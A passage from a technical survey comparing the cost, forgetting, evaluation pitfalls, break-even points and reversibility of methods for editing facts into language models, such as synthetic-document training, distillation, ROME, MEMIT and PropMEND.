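### The cost of one edit

The sentence about Burnham is about a dozen tokens long, and a direct weight editor needs little else. The table compares this with the generated text in each study, assuming 100 tokens per *New News* conversation and 250 tokens per SEAL text covering five facts. The EntiGraph figure multiplies a 12-token sentence by the study's ratio of 350 generated tokens per source token.

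| Method | Tokens generated per fact | Passes over the text | Tokens trained on | Multiple of one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 0 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| SEAL | 50 | 10 | 500 | 42 |
| EntiGraph | 4,200 | 2 | 8,400 | 700 |
| *New News* | 102,000 | 4 | 410,000 | 34,000 |
| Synthetic documents | 20 million | 1 | 20 million | 1.7 million |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and their units differ. A "fact" for Slocum and colleagues is a whole scenario that contradicts what the model knows, while each EntiGraph text covers many related facts. SEAL's figure leaves out the original passage and about 24 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, which an operator runs only once. The figure for synthetic documents leaves out the web pages, which add to the training compute.

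Slocum and colleagues probably used more text than many edits need. Models typically began to adopt the false claims after training on 1 to 5 million tokens, and for plausible claims, training several times on a smaller set of documents worked about as well. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes a much smaller set for invented facts, with 200 to 300 short texts (roughly 4,000 to 6,000 tokens) per entity in each language.

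Generating 20 million tokens cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. At that volume per edit, a thousand edits would cost $16,000 to $80,000 before any training. At EntiGraph's ratio of generated to source text and Haiku's price, text for a thousand one-sentence edits would cost about $17. Spending $16 to $80 per edit might be reasonable for an important change, but hardly for routine updates such as new officeholders.

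### Coverage or variety

More text might help because some of it states the consequence being tested. Among thousands of documents about Burnham, some will probably say that the prime minister was born in 1970. Alternatively, training on the fact in many settings might change how the model stores it, so that the model can work out consequences that no document mentions. If the gain comes from documents that state the consequences, an operator has to anticipate every important one.

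EntiGraph's simplified model relies entirely on coverage. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) makes the related argument that repeating the same prompt and output adds no information, so a generator should move on to cases it hasn't covered. The document experiment by Slocum and colleagues seems to favour variety, but it can't separate the effect of variety from that of coverage, because a prompt for a safety manual produces different consequences from a prompt for a recipe, as well as different wording.

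A cleaner experiment would remove one class of consequence from the training text, such as every mention of the prime minister's age or birth year. It would then vary the wording and settings while keeping the number of tokens fixed, and test the model on the missing class without letting it reason in writing. Accuracy should rise with more varied text if variety is the explanation, and stay low if coverage is. K-Edit came close to the first half of this design, and about half of its gain survived when the tested links were missing, but it didn't vary the wording.

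Studies from 2026 suggest that practice at recalling facts helps a model even when those facts are unrelated to the ones it is tested on. Han and colleagues trained a model on a mix of documents about the QuALITY stories and question-answer pairs about unrelated medical records. It did better on the stories than when trained on the documents alone. Questions about the stories themselves helped more, so the content mattered too.

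Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, isolated this effect with invented capitals. One small model was first trained on some facts in five forms, including questions and commands, while another was trained on them only as statements. Both then learned new capitals from identical statements. When asked in a list format that neither had been trained on, the first model gave 97.7% of the new capitals and the second gave none. Practice on currencies instead of capitals worked almost as well. But the benefit was small for request forms that shared no pair of adjacent tokens with the practised ones, and the test covered only recall.

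The closest 2026 test of consequences keeps the new fact in the prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, with 200 to 500 documents per fact, each preceded by the relevant fact. They then prompted the model with a fact it had not been trained on. When tested on causal implications and Fermi estimates, it used most kinds of fact nearly as often as a model trained on 10,000 documents about that one fact.

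Coverage can't explain this result, because no training document was about the new fact. But Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as a success only if the model used the fact without citing the prompt as its source. The original model also used the fact often, but almost always cited the prompt. Much of the measured gain may therefore be a change in how the model presents the fact, with a smaller change in its ability to reason from it.

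## Forgetting and cost when edits accumulate

Most of these experiments edited a fresh copy of a model once, but keeping a model up to date requires repeated edits. MeLLo and Deductive Closure Training both lost accuracy as the number of edits grew. Distillation worked for 150 entities, but only in a single joint run.

### Twenty facts, one after another

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, wrote twenty invented facts into Qwen3-4B in sequence. For each fact they trained a new low-rank adapter and merged it into the weights before starting on the next. Most of the facts contradict ordinary knowledge. One is that zorvathine, an invented metal, melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. The researchers asked five kinds of question about each fact:

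- **Recall:** how zorvathine changes between solid and liquid.
- **Paraphrase:** the same question in other words.
- **Application:** how to turn solid zorvathine into a liquid.
- **Composition:** whether a zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen and stay solid.
- **Counterfactual:** how zorvathine differs from an ordinary metal when it cools.

Strict grading requires the conclusion the question asks for. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that only states the fact, so the difference between the two scores measures how often a model states a fact without using it.

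The simplest training repeated one statement in two formats. Varied training used 24 examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, a short scenario showing a consequence, and a contrast with common knowledge. Three kinds of distillation used the same 24 prompts and included the fact in the teacher's prompt. The table shows strict accuracy on the first nineteen facts after the twentieth write, excluding counterfactual questions.

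| Training used for every fact | Earlier facts, strict accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 1 |
| Off-policy distillation | 13 |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 27 |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 31 |
| Fine-tuning on varied examples | 46 |

On a second set of facts, repeated statements gave 2.9% and varied examples 36.8%.

Distillation's low scores are surprising, since its supporters recommend it for reducing forgetting, but the comparison put distillation at a disadvantage. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the answers used for fine-tuning, while distillation discarded those answers and relied on a 4-billion-parameter teacher. That teacher was the model as it stood before each write, so it carried any damage from earlier writes. In Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, by contrast, the teacher's prompt included a correct answer.

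A separate experiment varied how an early fact and the ten facts that followed it were trained. The table shows strict accuracy on the early fact, in percent, after the later facts were trained, over 24 early facts and three runs each.

| Training of the early fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Varied training of the later facts raised accuracy by 37.6 points on average (95% interval 28.9 to 46.3). Varied training of the early fact itself changed it by −2.4 points, indistinguishable from zero. An operator therefore can't protect the Burnham edit by training it more carefully, because whether it survives depends on how much later edits change the weights. Variety may not be the cause, since 24 steps on one sentence move the weights further than 24 steps on different sentences, and O'Neill and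 colleagues did not hold the size of the change constant.

A further experiment tested whether varied training works only because it includes worked consequences. With 192 training steps, replacing the repeated statement with 24 recall and paraphrase prompts cut the gap between stating and using a fact from 27.4 to 5.4 points. This favours variety over coverage of consequences as an explanation, at least for these questions. But the questions name the subject of the fact, so the model doesn't first have to identify a bridge entity, which is the step where paraphrases failed in Shi's tests.

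Later writes may block access to a fact without erasing it. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact after the twentieth write, yet the log-probability of the fact's statement had kept a median 69% of the increase it gained when the fact was written. Of the wrong answers, 68.8% contained material from a later fact. For example, a question about the British prime minister might bring up a name from a later edit. The log-probability of one sentence is only indirect evidence that the fact remains.

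Even the best method seriously damaged the model's general ability. After twenty varied writes, accuracy on 100 general questions, mostly mathematics and MMLU, fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. The model could use fewer than half of the twenty written facts without them in its prompt. When they were put back in the prompt, it could still use them, answering 77% of application and composition questions correctly.

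### The loss of facts nobody edited

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested whether it still remembered other facts it had known. Accuracy on those other facts fell by about 15 points from its peak as the model learned the new ones, but barely fell when the training set contained only known facts.

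Their remedy adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss,

L = L_task + λ KL(teacher ‖ student),

where the teacher is a frozen copy of the model after one pass over the known facts. Unlike the teacher in context distillation, it never sees the new facts. Its job is to hold the rest of the student's behaviour in place. The penalty reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well, ending less than 1.5 points behind ordinary fine-tuning. Training only the attention layers also protected old facts, but the model then learned just 1% of the new ones.

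The damage depended on how closely the new subjects resembled old ones. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. With a million place names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With a million random identifiers, it fell by at most 4. They explain this by treating the weights as a lookup table, much as ROME does. Learning a new fact changes the score of an answer to an old question by

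(effect on that answer) × (overlap between the two subjects' keys),

so the nearest subjects suffer most. An edit to the British prime minister should accordingly do more harm to other heads of government than to facts about chemistry, which matches the pattern Shi found.

The result may not transfer fully to edits, because the facts it tested were new to the model and the teacher had no firm answer that conflicted with them. In an edit, a teacher that still predicts "Starmer" would pull the student back towards that answer on every example about the office, unless the operator applied the penalty only to other text.

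### A thousand direct edits

Methods that edit a model's weights directly score much higher in their original tests than in ordinary use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a test called QAEdit from three public question sets and edited models to correct their own wrong answers. After a single edit to Llama-2-7B-chat, six methods averaged 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual evaluation.

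Four features of that evaluation inflate the scores. It tests an edit with the same bare prompt used to make it. It uses teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens as the model answers, so a model that would have begun with "Keir" is given "Andy" and only has to add "Burnham". It gives partial credit for each matching token. It also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides anything the model would have written next. The table shows how Llama-3-8B's scores change as these features are removed one by one, using results from several of the paper's experiments. Scores are percentages, with one edit at a time.

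| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual evaluation | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| With a task instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| Without teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| With another model judging the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| With no cut-off at the correct length | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

The cut-off accounts for the largest drop in every column. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or contradicted it.

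The next table shows results for Llama-2-7B-chat after 1,000 edits made one at a time. GRACE keeps edits as entries beside a layer, and WISE writes them into a separate copy of one weight matrix.

| Method | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, usual test | 1,000 edits, realistic test | Locality, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 61.1 | 97.3 | 53.1 | 7.2 |
| MEND | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
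| ROME | 58.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 55.2 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 1.2 | 37.0 | 1.5 | 100.0 |
| WISE | 21.6 | 80.2 | 19.5 | 18.4 |

After editing with ROME or MEMIT, the model could no longer recall the edits or answer unrelated questions. Fine-tuning kept about half of its edits but almost none of the unrelated answers, and GRACE did the reverse. MEMIT did best when it made all the edits in one batch, but no method or batch size that Yang and colleagues tried on Llama-3-8B reached 30% recall for 1,000 edits. These scores cover only the edits themselves, so accuracy on their consequences would probably be lower.

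Long sequences of edits remain difficult for most editing methods. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), most of the existing methods tested performed poorly after 6,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, and fine-tuning, MEND and PMET deteriorated quickly. *EngramEdit* (2026), which writes edits to a memory component of the model, had more encouraging results. Its edits stayed effective through 5,000 edits in batches of 100, and unrelated knowledge stayed largely intact.

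Standard tests can also miss the damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 sequential edits with five combinations of model and method. Three of the edited models fell to chance on MMLU, although edit success was still 100% and locality looked normal. A cautious low-rank fine-tuning run left MMLU unchanged, but Anand also measured how strongly the model preferred its remembered answer to one in an inserted passage, for unedited facts. The spread of that preference across facts fell by 36%, so the model distinguished less between cases where it should trust a document and cases where it shouldn't. This is a particular problem for anyone who combines weight edits with retrieval.

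### Time and memory per edit

An editing method can need extra time and memory to make an edit, to answer each later question, and to prepare before its first edit. These requirements are easy to confuse. Liu and colleagues measured the first two together by running 50 examples from Controlled RippleEdit on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The unedited model took 61 seconds and used 6,763 MiB of memory. The table shows how much each method added.

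| Method | Added seconds, 50 examples | Seconds per edit | Added memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact in the prompt | none | 0 | 20 |
| PropMEND | 102 | 2.0 | 10,217 |
| MEND, five layers | 111 | 2.2 | 8,747 |
| MEMIT | 1,059 | 21.2 | 4,966 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1,442 | 28.8 | 25,160 |

MEMIT needed the least memory of the weight-changing methods, and full fine-tuning the most. These two were also the slowest, but their order depends on the set-up. With Llama-3.2-1B on another machine, MEMIT added 1,291 seconds and fine-tuning 920. Much of fine-tuning's time was probably overhead, such as reloading weights, because it took only four gradient steps on a short story, which such a GPU should finish in far less than 29 seconds.

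PropMEND's fast edits require a one-time training run of about 10 hours. If that run used the same machine, PropMEND would take less total time than full fine-tuning after about 1,340 edits (36,000 seconds of training ÷ 26.8 seconds saved per edit) and less than MEMIT after about 1,880. Nobody has shown that PropMEND can successfully make that many edits to one model in sequence.

### When a weight change pays for itself

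A fact in the prompt costs nothing to install, but the model has to read it again with every question. If an edit takes T seconds, the fact is k tokens long and the machine reads r tokens per second, the weight change becomes cheaper after

n = T × r ÷ k questions.

Suppose a story is 40 tokens long and the machine reads 10,000 tokens per second, a modest rate for a model this small. Including the story in the prompt then adds 4 milliseconds per question. PropMEND breaks even after about 500 questions, MEMIT after 5,300 and full fine-tuning after 7,200. Spreading PropMEND's 10 hours of training over 1,000 edits raises its break-even point to about 9,500 questions. A faster machine raises all of these break-even points. Caching, which lets a system reuse its earlier processing of a fixed prompt, also raises them.

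If every prompt lists all the edits, the break-even point is the same for one edit as for a thousand, because the editing time and the prompt grow together. But a retrieval system that fetches four stories per question adds only 16 milliseconds to each question, excluding search time, however many stories it stores. Compared with that system, a thousand PropMEND edits would break even after about 127,000 questions, even without counting the one-time training. Compared with MeLLo, which took 13 to 22 seconds per question on a larger model, the same edits would break even after very roughly 100 to 160 questions.

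Methods that generate training text need a different calculation. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading one. The table assumes a 12-token fact, a generator the same size as the edited model, and 50 tokens for each of the 24 varied examples. The other amounts of text are rough estimates for each study.

| Training text for one fact | Tokens generated | Tokens trained on | Questions to break even |
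|---|---|---|---|
| 24 varied examples | 1,200 | 1,200 | 400 |
| EntiGraph's ratio of text to source | 4,200 | 8,400 | 2,450 |
| *New News* conversations | 102,000 | 410,000 | 111,000 |
| 40,000 synthetic documents | 20 million | 20 million | 6.7 million |

The last row makes the synthetic documents look worse than they are if the alternative is a long description of a whole scenario. Compared with a 1,000-token prompt, they would break even after 80,000 questions. A popular chatbot could get any of these numbers of questions about an important fact, but most facts will never come up that often.

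The calculation also assumes that both options answer equally well. On the familiar questions in Controlled RippleEdit, MEMIT scored only a quarter as high as the prompt, so for most purposes it would be the worse choice even if it were free.

### Undoing an edit

An operator can undo an edit made with a prompt or a memory editor by deleting a sentence, which restores the model exactly. A separate adapter, such as one from Doc-to-LoRA, is just as easy to remove until someone merges it into the weights. After a merge, the operator can subtract a saved weight change, but any later edits were computed on weights that included it. To avoid this problem, the operator can restore a copy saved before the unwanted edit and repeat the later edits. At the speeds measured above, repeating 999 edits would take about 34 minutes with PropMEND and 8 hours with full fine-tuning.

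Someone who has only the edited model can sometimes recover the old answer, because direct editors leave much of it in place. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, split the edited matrix into components by singular value decomposition and removed the largest few, where a ROME edit tends to concentrate. This restored the original next token for up to 94% of single edits to GPT2-XL, 80% for Llama 3 and 63% for Qwen2.5. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, zeroed one fixed set of weights, between 4.5% and 15.3% of an edited layer. This made the old object more likely than the new one again for 68% to 82% of the ROME and MEMIT edits that had not been used to choose those weights. They conclude that these edits fail to propagate because they suppress the old fact instead of overwriting it.

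Removing one edit while keeping the others is harder. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 100 edits and tried to undo 50 without the original model. Their method shrinks selected entries within the largest components, and they compared it with using AlphaEdit to write the old answers back. In the table, "undone" is the percentage of targeted facts for which Llama-3-8B again gave the original model's next token, and "kept" is the percentage of other edits for which its next token did not change.

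| Edits | Writing back: undone | Writing back: kept | Shrinking: undone | Shrinking: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, CounterFact | 76 | 91 | 76 | 84 |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 59 | 77 | 59 | 55 |
| ROME, ZsRE | 61 | 86 | 73 | 87 |
| MEMIT, ZsRE | 38 | 47 | 47 | 49 |

MEMIT's edits are harder to remove, probably because MEMIT spreads each one over several layers. Undoing a single edit by writing back the old answer was much safer, and usually left at least 95% of the other edits unchanged.

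In a Llama-3-8B model edited with MEMIT, undoing edits barely changed scores on six general language tasks, but Jiang and colleagues did not test the consequences of the edits. Methods that train on consequences add another problem, because they store each consequence in the weights as a separate statement. When Burnham leaves office, replacing his name may not remove the statement that the prime minister was born in 1970. The operator would have to record every consequence used in training and correct each one that no longer holds.
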